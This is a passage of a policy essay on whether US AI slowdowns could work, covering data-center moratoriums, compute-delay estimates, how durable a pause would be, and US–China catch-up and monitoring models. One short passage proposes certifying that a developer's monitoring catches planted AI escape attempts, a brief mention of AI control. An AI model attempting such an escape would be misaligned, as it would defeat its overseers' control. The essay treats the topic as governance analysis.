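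On November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for one. Even if all 47 were in the House, they would provide only about a fifth of the 218 votes needed to pass a bill there. Other members may support a moratorium without having campaigned on it, but the bill would face the same Senate and president as the bills to limit AI training.

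Texas could matter sooner. It accounts for 25 to 30 percent of planned US data center capacity, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had encouraged the industry to come, but before losing the election he paused new data center connections to the power grid during an energy audit. The pause doesn't necessarily stop construction, because developers can build their own gas plants.

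Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him, has promised to halt all data center approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. A governor may not be able to do this alone, since local governments issue many of the permits. The Texas legislature meets from January to the end of May 2027 and then has no regular session until 2029. If lawmakers haven't agreed by the end of the 2027 session, Hinojosa will have to call a special session, drop the halt or defend it for another year and a half.

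### From a refused permit to slower AI

Refusing permits limits future capacity, but companies already have a lot of capacity under construction. Developers with final approval often have a legal right to finish building even if the rules change. For example, Bisnow reported that Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to restrict future projects only after officials had approved a $15 billion campus planned by OpenAI and Oracle.

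The best available figures suggest that local bans have had little effect on total data center capacity so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 bans have delayed three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6 percent of the expected capacity. That figure excludes projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition, so the real effect is probably larger. Praveen Agrawal, a banker who follows the industry, told NDTV that capacity under construction should keep AI on track through 2028 and that the bigger risk is to later projects.

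A company that can't build in one town can try another, sue, or look for federal land, where local zoning generally doesn't apply. Holzman's *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers* describes a project in Kentucky that is likely to be the first on federal land, and a developer in Arkansas that is suing a county over its new rules. Some companies will go abroad. OpenAI and its partners are already building a large campus in Abu Dhabi, though sending advanced chips there requires US government approval.

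Companies can also build smaller data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a data center just under a 25-megawatt limit could run about 12,500 chips, and 10,000 would be enough to reach the Sanders–Casar training threshold in 29 days. The largest training runs now use far more chips, and splitting a run between distant sites is difficult, but small sites can serve customers and free larger ones for training.

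If a company does end up with less compute, it could protect its research by cutting what it uses to serve customers. The company in Gan's model starts with 45 percent of its compute serving customers. If it lost a tenth of its total compute, it could reduce that to 35 percent of the original total and leave its research untouched. Customers would get slower service or pay more, and AI would advance at the same speed. A company might resist this because customers pay for the research.

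Better algorithms make up for some of the lost hardware. Suppose a company has a fraction f less compute than it would otherwise have had, and cuts everything equally. It then reaches each level of capability later by roughly:

delay = D × log₂[1 / (1 − f)]

D is the time effective compute takes to double, counting both more hardware and better algorithms. Gan assumes that hardware doubles every six months, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. Together these give 1/D = 1/6 + 1/8, so D is about 3.4 months. At that rate, losing 10 percent of its compute would put the company about 16 days behind, and losing a quarter would put it six weeks behind.

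These delays are short because the rest of the company's compute keeps growing. A national moratorium could stop much of that growth. If the amount of hardware stopped growing, only algorithms would improve, and effective compute would double every eight months instead of every 3.4. A year's progress would then equal about five months' progress at the normal rate. The real slowdown might be smaller, because companies could put more efficient chips in existing buildings or build abroad, or larger, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. Either way, the delay would keep growing as long as the moratorium lasted.

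### A site refused in March 2027

Suppose a company asks an Ohio town to approve a 500-megawatt data center that would start running chips 22 months after approval. The example is invented, but 22 months is plausible for a site of this size. xAI got its first Memphis data center running in about four months, partly because it used an existing factory.

| Date | If the town approves | If the town refuses |
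|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The company prepares to build | The company looks for another site |
| December 2027 | Construction is well under way | A town in another state approves the project |
| January 2029 | The data center opens | Construction is well under way |
| October 2029 | The data center has run for nine months | The replacement opens |

The refusal doesn't affect the company's compute until January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. If the company would otherwise have had 5 gigawatts by then, it has 10 percent less until October. By the formula, the nine-month delay to the building puts the company's models about 16 days behind. If the company takes the whole loss from the compute it uses to serve customers, the delay to its models is close to zero.

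Refusing a new data center might also come too late to matter. If AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone in 2027, the AI Futures Project's earliest median estimate, most of the period that a slowdown is meant to lengthen could be over before the data center would have opened.

Higher prices could have an effect sooner. The National Law Review article advises developers that new limits make existing data centers more valuable and may raise their rents. But frontier companies can afford higher rents more easily than universities and small startups. A shortage of computing could therefore hurt other users first and leave frontier companies with less competition.

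Even a large delay would not automatically produce more safety research. None of the local measures requires such research, and a company short of compute might cut safety work first because it brings in no revenue. In Gan's model, most of the benefit of a pause came from moving compute to safety research, but a construction limit doesn't free any compute to move. And if companies kept buying chips during a moratorium, they could install the backlog as soon as the moratorium ended.

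### A coalition, or a deal on electricity?

Supporters of a slowdown hope that people who organize against data centers will go on to demand limits on AI itself. Sanders linked the two after the election, when he called for a national moratorium and accused technology "oligarchs" of harming the environment, jobs and "humanity's future". James Talarico, the new Democratic senator from Texas, said that data centers bring together people's worries about the cost of living, corruption and AI, according to Tom's Guide's *Here's what James Talarico, Abdul El-Sayed and other US midterm election winners* (2026).

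Talarico's actual plan is much narrower. He would end special tax deals, make data centers pay for the grid improvements they need, reduce their water use and let towns decide whether to accept them. A company could comply with all of this and still train the world's largest model. Common Dreams' *Data Center Opposition Helped Democrats Win* (2026), an opinion piece by an opponent of data centers, asks legislators for clean air, reliable water, affordable electricity, protected farmland and transparent government. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the Upper Sandusky ban, says she doesn't oppose AI in general.

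The other view is that most voters want lower electricity bills and would accept data centers that reduced them. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for legislation meant to protect households from the electricity costs of large new users. Senate Democrats blocked it, and Schumer called it a fraud. Clark writes that many people thought Schumer wanted to deny a success to Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who had introduced such a bill in the Senate. Husted has since lost his election, so that reason to block a deal no longer applies.

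Promises about electricity bills did not shield the industry from voters in November. The White House had already persuaded companies to sign a pledge to protect other electricity customers, and Trump had ordered data centers to pay "energy dividends" to their neighbors, Tom's Hardware reports. Voters may have distrusted the promises, or they may also have cared about land and about noise, which a rebate doesn't reduce.

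The evidence favors the second view for most voters. A good enough deal on electricity would probably reduce the opposition, and it might even speed up AI by making permits easier to get. The coalition argument is more plausible for organizers and politicians. People who have won a local campaign know how to win another, and a representative elected after campaigning for a data center moratorium has already been willing to fight the AI companies once. But a vote for that moratorium wouldn't show that they would also limit training. Sponsoring the Sanders–Casar bill or the Frontier Act in 2027 would be better evidence, especially if Congress had already passed a law on electricity costs.

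## Would a slowdown survive a change of party control?

A slowdown that Congress ordered in 2027 would pass to a new president in January 2029, and perhaps to a Congress with a different majority. An administration that disliked it could end it on the first day or might never get the votes to do so, depending on the slowdown's legal form.

### What it takes to undo each kind of rule

| Form | Who can end it | What they need |
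|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Any later president | A signature |
| Agency rule | The agency | Usually a new rulemaking, with reasons that hold up in court |
| Recent agency rule | Congress and the president | Simple majorities and a signature |
| Statute | Congress and the president | In practice 60 senators, a House majority and a signature |
| Condition in a yearly spending law | Congress | Nothing, since it lapses unless Congress renews it |
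| Treaty | In practice, the president | Notice to the other countries |

An agency rule is harder to undo than an executive order because the agency has to justify the change. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for dropping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without an adequate reason. But if an agency finishes a rule late in a presidency, the next Congress can cancel it under the Congressional Review Act without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule afterward. In 2017 Republicans canceled more than a dozen of the Obama administration's rules this way.

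A statute is hard to repeal for the same reasons it is hard to pass. But if Democrats abolished the Senate's 60-vote rule to pass a pause, Republicans could later repeal the pause with 51 votes.

Some spending conditions have lasted for many years, even though they look like the weakest form of restriction, because nobody wanted the fight that removing them would cause. Since December 2015, yearly spending laws have stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. A House subcommittee left the condition out in 2019, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Congress also renewed a ban on most new offshore oil drilling every year from the early 1980s until 2008, when gasoline prices hit a record and it let the ban lapse. Frontier AI companies don't train their models with federal money, though, so a spending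 condition would work only if they already needed a regulator's approval and Congress forbade the regulator to spend money on granting it.

Joining a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but presidents have left treaties on their own. In 2019, without a vote in Congress, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had followed the nuclear freeze campaign.

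### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made companies report their largest training runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls it the first example of a compute threshold in practice. Companies training models above the main threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft and their safety test results. A lower threshold, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

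Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI 448 days after Biden signed it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their advanced AI models and computing clusters, but it hadn't finished the rule, so the new administration had no final rule to repeal.

A finished rule did only slightly better. In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips and the most advanced models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

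The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department set up to test models, was the part of his AI policy that survived. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and shifted its mission toward national security and competitiveness, but kept it testing models. It probably survived because officials in both parties want to know what the newest models can do. An office created to restrict companies would have had less support.

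A Democratic president could revoke Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model sharing just as fast.

### How long federal programs last

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, traced the history of every domestic federal program created between 1971 and 2003. They found that ending programs and restructuring them were both common. Congress was more likely to end a program, restructure it or cut its spending when the party makeup of Congress differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created the program.

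This makes anything the Democrats pass in 2027 less likely to last. Their House majority is the largest since 1992, so it will probably shrink even if they keep control, and each later Congress will be less like the one that passed the law.

An earlier study, Lewis (2002), reached a similar conclusion about federal agencies. It found that 62 percent of those created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. After the 1994 election, for example, the new Republican majority set out to close three science agencies in the Interior Department. It abolished the Bureau of Mines and folded the National Biological Service into the third agency, the Geological Survey, which survived.

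Good performance may not do much to protect a federal program from being ended. Kasdin and McCann (2022), in *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff, then checked their answers against budget data and the government's own ratings of its programs. Changes in party control of Congress and the president's budget requests affected which programs ended, but the performance ratings did not seem to.

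Evidence from the states, by contrast, suggests that policies tend to last. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a study of state referendums, estimates a policy's half-life at about 50 years. If the risk of repeal were the same every year, a law would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving eight years. The actual chance would be somewhat lower, because most repeals come in the first few decades.

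The two sets of results cover different kinds of policy. A federal program needs money and staff every year, so its opponents get a yearly chance to cut it. Many policies that voters approve need neither, and state politicians may be reluctant to overturn a public vote. A flat limit on training runs is closer to the voter-approved policies. A rule that makes companies spend a share of their compute on safety research would need auditors, and Congress could weaken it by cutting their budget. Neither study covers restraints on an industry as rich and fast-growing as frontier AI, so I would not rely heavily on either number.

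### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. The moratorium began with a law sponsored by the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrats Jim Exon and George Mitchell (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Testing Ban*). The bill had 52 Senate co-sponsors in July 1992 (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Defense Secretary Dick Cheney rejected the argument that an American halt would discourage countries such as Iraq and North Korea from seeking nuclear weapons.

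Supporters put the moratorium in a spending bill that also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, President George H. W. Bush's home state. Bush objected to the testing provision and signed the bill anyway, a month before an election. Under *Public Law 102-377* (1992), the halt came in stages:

1. There would be no tests for nine months, until July 1993.
2. Until the end of September 1996, the government could carry out up to 15 tests, mostly of warheads with new safety features. The president first had to send Congress a yearly report and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to block the tests.
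3. After that there would be no tests at all, unless another country tested.

Spending laws normally cover one year, but the drafters applied this section to money from "any other Act" and "any other fiscal year", so it did not expire with the rest of the law.

Bill Clinton never used the 15 tests. He extended the halt and signed a worldwide test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by a vote of 48 to 51. The prohibition in American law had already lifted under its own terms when India and Pakistan tested in 1998. The clause is still in the federal code, according to Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, but for 28 years the moratorium has been a policy that each president chose to continue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) records that Trump's first administration restated it in 2018 and Biden's in 2022.

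The weapons laboratories had the most to lose from a halt to nuclear testing, but they got a large scientific program to replace the tests, which helps explain why the moratorium lasted. In 1993 Clinton approved what became the stockpile stewardship program, in which the laboratories check warheads with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. By May 2024 they had done 34 of these experiments since the moratorium began. The laboratory directors report every year on whether the weapons still work. For 2026 the government requested $4.2 billion for the research and engineering budget that supports this work.

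Restarting nuclear testing is also slow. The government stays ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, and a 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that safety and environmental rules accounted for more of the delay than engineering did. A president who gave the order on the first day in office might wait until the third year for a test, though the president could declare an emergency and waive the rules.

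That protection may soon be challenged. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and two months later the Congressional Research Service still could not tell what, if anything, would change. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the weapons program, described an underground explosion in Nevada on September 30, 2026 as a chemical explosion meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. In October 2026, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that Washington had not clearly stated whether nuclear tests would resume.

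Ernest Moniz, Obama's former energy secretary, argues that the 1992 law prompted other countries to stop testing nuclear weapons. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022), he notes that only North Korea has tested since 1998. The American example can't have been the whole cause, because France and China kept testing until 1996, when the test-ban treaty was nearly finished.

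Halting nuclear tests affected competition differently from the way an AI pause would. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests, more than any other country, so a halt preserved its advantage. Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos laboratory, opposes new tests because they would let Russia and China catch up. A country that stops training frontier models while others continue loses its advantage. As with the missiles of the 1980s, the government was halting only its own work. Other countries can detect large underground explosions with seismometers, but a data center training a model looks like any other busy data center.

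The replacement program is the part that applies best to AI. If a slowdown funded large amounts of safety research, the engineers and companies doing that work would have a reason to defend it. They would have a strong reason to lobby for its end if it only required them to stop.

### The pause on virus research

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals through the air. Earlier that year, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let roughly half of them continue.

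The government planned to lift the pause once it had a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. That took longer than anyone had hoped:

- An advisory board commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and gave its final advice in May 2016.
- The Obama White House published guidance for a review process on January 9, 2017, 11 days before Trump took office.
- The health department adopted a process that followed the guidance on December 19, 2017, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day.

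The pause began under a Democrat and ended under a Republican, but the change of party didn't end it. Trump's officials followed the process for lifting it that Obama's officials had written. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a new administration will always cancel its predecessor's pause, but little money was at stake and most voters had never heard of the subject.

Writing a review process for about 20 projects took more than three years, inside a department that already existed. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause a whole industry until a new department had done something similar. The earlier process was also fairly weak, and only a handful of projects went through it in the next several years.

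The parties then reversed positions. After COVID-19, many Republicans came to believe that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. The parties' positions on AI are newer and less settled than their positions on taxes or guns, and an accident could change them too.

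The government could impose both pauses on virus research without a law because it was paying for the research, but it cannot stop a frontier AI company by withholding a grant.

### Rules that weaken without a repeal

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out the biggest models and ignored how people used them.

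A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability, or forbid dangerous releases. The legislature's version of New York's law would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of it. The remaining law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a summary published by Mondaq in April 2026. Both laws give the public information it would not otherwise have, but neither slows AI development.

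The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect on July 27, days before the deadline, and postponed those duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The postponement did not cover the Act's separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which matter more to a slowdown.

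Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models. Its AI update of September 7, 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for one.

All of this happened without a change of party control. Democrats ran California and New York throughout, and Labour has governed Britain since it made the promise. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause without a change of leadership. Lobbying, unfinished standards and the fear of falling behind can weaken a rule while its supporters are still in office.

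A fixed compute limit also weakens over time, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends a mechanism for updating any threshold. But if updates depend on a regulator, a president who opposes the limit can let it weaken by appointing someone who won't update it. Congress could instead write a schedule into the law that lowers the limit every year unless the regulator shows that progress has been slower than the schedule assumes.

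### When a temporary pause becomes permanent

To opponents of an AI pause, the nuclear test moratorium is a warning. A nine-month stop has lasted 34 years.

In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. It still hasn't, and the ban is still in force. The power companies that wanted to build could not meet the condition themselves, and the officials who could meet it had other priorities. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has a similar weakness because it requires a "broad scientific consensus", which a developer cannot produce by doing good work.

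The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. In 1994 a Democratic Congress passed a ban on certain semiautomatic "assault weapons" with a ten-year sunset clause. President George W. Bush said he would sign an extension, but a Republican Congress let the ban expire in 2004, so opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it.

A sunset clause matters most under divided government, when it is hard to pass anything:

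| Who controls Washington when the date arrives | Permanent law | Law with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the pause | Continues | Continues if 60 senators agree |
| Neither side | Continues | Ends unless the two sides make a deal |
| Opponents of the pause | Continues unless they find 60 senators | Ends |

A two-year sunset clause in a law passed in mid-2027 would expire in mid-2029, a few months into the next presidency, so whoever won the 2028 elections would decide whether to renew it. Supporters of a pause would want a later date, but opponents might accept a pause only with the earlier one.

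Another option is to set conditions in advance for ending a pause. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes this for nuclear weapons. Before each test, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration would have to certify that simulations could not provide the needed information and that the purpose was important enough to end the moratorium. The president could replace an agency head who refused to certify, but the requirement would force an administration to defend its reasons and might delay it by some months.

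For AI, the test should be one a company can meet by its own work. For example, a developer could resume training above the limit once outside evaluators had confirmed that its monitoring caught a stated share of planted attempts to escape. Such a test would also reward safety research. The danger is the opposite of the one in California's nuclear law, because a company with a great deal of money at stake will look for the easiest way to pass, and a badly chosen test would let it through.

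Scheduled votes would keep the decision with Congress. The 1992 law gave members 90 days to block each year's testing plan, but only by a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had no simpler way to overrule the executive branch. Opponents would therefore have needed two-thirds of both chambers to block tests the president wanted. An AI law could instead let a pause end only if Congress voted to approve the regulator's report, with a guaranteed floor vote and no 60-vote requirement in the Senate. A president who opposed the pause could then not end it just by having the regulator submit a report.

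Combining these approaches seems better than choosing one. A law could let each company leave the pause by passing a test, schedule a yearly vote on the whole arrangement, and set an expiry date in the early 2030s in case the tests turn out to be impossible. That would give opponents several ways to escape the pause, which is a drawback if AI is still dangerous when the date comes, but it would also make the pause easier to enact.

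### Could a new department resist a hostile president?

The Sanders–Casar bill would put a cabinet secretary in charge of AI, and a president can fire a cabinet secretary at any time. Congress used to be able to create a commission instead, with members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court took away most of Congress's power to protect regulators from being fired by the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it ruled 6 to 3 that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and it overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, which includes writing binding rules,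 deciding cases and suing companies. An AI regulator that could stop a training run would at least write binding rules, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. On the same day, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, keep her job while her lawsuit continued. The vote was 5 to 4, Texas Standard reported. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. On either reading, the decision offers little protection to a new AI agency, which would have no historical tradition.

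A separate source of money would not be enough either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has one, but in February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told staff to stop nearly all work even though the law that created the bureau was still in force.

Congress can still control how an agency acts. It could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party. It could also require Senate confirmation for more of the senior staff. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can leave an agency slow or unable to act.

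A paralyzed agency could end a slowdown or preserve it, depending on what the law allows when the agency does nothing. Under the Frontier Act, companies may train models unless the commerce secretary steps in, so paralysis would leave them unrestrained. If companies instead needed a license before a large training run, paralysis would stop those runs. Suppose the law required four of five commissioners to approve each license. A president who opposed the limit could fire the two who kept voting no, but the remaining three could not approve a license until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

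This is strong protection, but it is also what opponents fear, because the Senate could turn a licensing rule into an indefinite ban by refusing to confirm anyone. A president could still decline to enforce the law, as Trump did with TikTok.

State officials are harder for a president to control because the president cannot fire them. A federal law could let state attorneys general sue a developer that trained without a license. It could perhaps let private citizens sue too, though federal courts would ask whether those citizens had suffered an injury of their own. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have reason to be careful about trading away state powers in a preemption deal, because after *Slaughter* those powers may be the only means of enforcement the president doesn't control.

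## Can the United States slow down before China agrees to?

A U.S. slowdown would bind only American companies, and opponents say China would use the time to take the lead. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American labs must preserve their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

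Amodei shares the worry that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign program, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites him for this objection. Trump treats it as a reason not to restrain the companies at all, but Amodei still wants his 60- to 90-day wait, which would use up only part of the U.S. lead if current estimates are about right.

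### How large is the lead?

Analysts usually measure the American lead by counting the months between an American model first reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, reported at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In 2026 the AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months.

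These figures agree fairly well, but they could all be off in the same direction. American companies have begun to hold back their strongest models, so comparing released models may understate the lead. But the theft of a single frontier model could erase most of that lead at once.

The lead in chips is probably longer. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own. This gap matters more for how fast China could advance without American models to learn from than for how good Chinese models are today.

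### Catching up with a leader that stops

A country six months behind might need more than six months to catch up with a leader that stopped, because some of its progress comes from the leader's work. For example, its researchers can read American papers or train their models on the answers of American models.

Suppose the follower is 30 points behind on some scale of capability and gains 5 points a month, which puts it six months behind. One of those points comes from its own research and four from learning from the leader. If the leader stops, less and less remains to learn. Once the gap has shrunk to 15 points, learning adds only 2 points a month, and near the end the follower makes little more than the 1 point it can manage alone. If G is the gap, a is the follower's own monthly progress and d is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, the time to catch up is:

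T = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

In the example, d is 4/30, so T is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months.

In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up over time, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated the share that would make two figures from the AI Futures Project consistent, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. His model therefore shows how both figures could be true, but it isn't independent evidence that China would need a year to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader and nothing to learn from it would close the same gap in 4.4 months.

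Washington could try to lengthen the 12 months. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the time to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it to only 13.3. Better security at American labs might therefore gain more time than tighter chip controls, though Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

He also tests what American rules would do while China kept racing. The table shows the chance of an AI catastrophe starting in either country.

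| American policy | If the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere | If each country stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 87% | 97% |
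| Monthly risk cap | 97% | 99% |

The lag and the risk cap reduced the danger in Gan's model of a single company, but they increase it in the first column here. Both rules hold American companies back late in development, which lets the follower catch up when models are most dangerous. Amodei's waiting period is a kind of lag, so it could have the same effect, although 60 to 90 days would give China much less time to catch up than the lag Gan tests.

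In the first column, a one-year pause with safety research lowers the risk to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent if both countries paused, so the United States would get nearly all the benefit by pausing alone. In the second column, it would get very little of the benefit that way. The difference depends on whether the first country with extremely capable AI could stop a catastrophe in the other, and Gan assumes an answer in each case.

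### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

The United States would have to end a unilateral pause before China caught up, but a joint pause could last as long as each country trusted the other not to cheat. Gan's main finding is that cheating gets easier the longer a joint pause lasts, because chips keep accumulating and a secret project that starts later can move faster. A follower that began cheating at the start would need 12 months to pass the paused leader, compared with 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 if it began after two. The capability gap is the same in each case, but after two years the leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond. Inspectors who took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough only in the early part of the pause, and by the end of the first year they would be too slow.

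Gan then asks how long both countries would still choose to cooperate, using invented scores. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both race. A 32 percent chance of this is enough to make cheating pointless:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32 percent, which makes monitoring more costly. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring costs each country 10.3/w, where w is the catch-up time in months. A country gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 − 1), so it won't accept a monitoring cost above that. The cost reaches 1.5 when w falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

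Two changes extend this considerably. One is for both countries to do the same amount of safety research, confirmed by inspectors, which makes the pause safer and therefore worth more to each. The other is halving the price of monitoring, which has a larger effect.

| Version of the example | How long both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main version | 18.9 months |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 months |
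| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |
| Two months needed to restart after catching a cheater | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
| Equal compute, with the follower still six months behind | Never |

Gan's example stops at 31.8 months because he assumes a planned pause of 36 months, and by then too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. The figure does not mark the point at which cooperation fails.

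These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he assumes that passing the frozen leader would be decisive. Yet in his simulation, the leader could restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first. The results also change a great deal if the scores reflect the actual danger in his scenario. If a race had an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made racing less deadly. Cooperation would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

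The general point is more convincing than any of the dates. Because growth in compute shortens the response time, an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer than one that limited only training.

### Breakout time

In arms control, "breakout time" is how long a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted the country's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, which would give other governments time to react.

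For AI, breakout time probably shrinks as the permitted models improve, because better models speed up the research that leads to the next ones. In Gan's 18-month scenario, which begins at the Automated Coder milestone, the first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three. Inspectors would have up to 18 months to catch someone racing to the end if countries paused at the start, but about three months if they paused halfway through the progress. Chips accumulated during the pause would shorten both periods.

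This is a strong argument against Bostrom's preference for a late pause, at least when the pause depends on catching cheaters. Its weakness is that inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody knows exactly which AI capability is dangerous or how far away it is. A government that wanted one year of warning might have to aim for two or three, which could mean confiscating chips or giving up models that companies already have.

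### Plan A and MIRI's agreement

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI keeps improving under joint supervision until 2035. Both countries then pause AI at the level of top human experts, work on alignment for five years, and resume development.

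MIRI's proposed agreement (Scher et al.) would stop much more AI development, and sooner. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed limit. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, but people could keep using existing AI.

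Nobody could gather more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the monitored threshold and about five years to reach the prohibited one.

| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2029 | As soon as governments are willing |
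| Limit | A pause from 2035, at the level of top human experts | No training above 10^24 operations, and restrictions on research |
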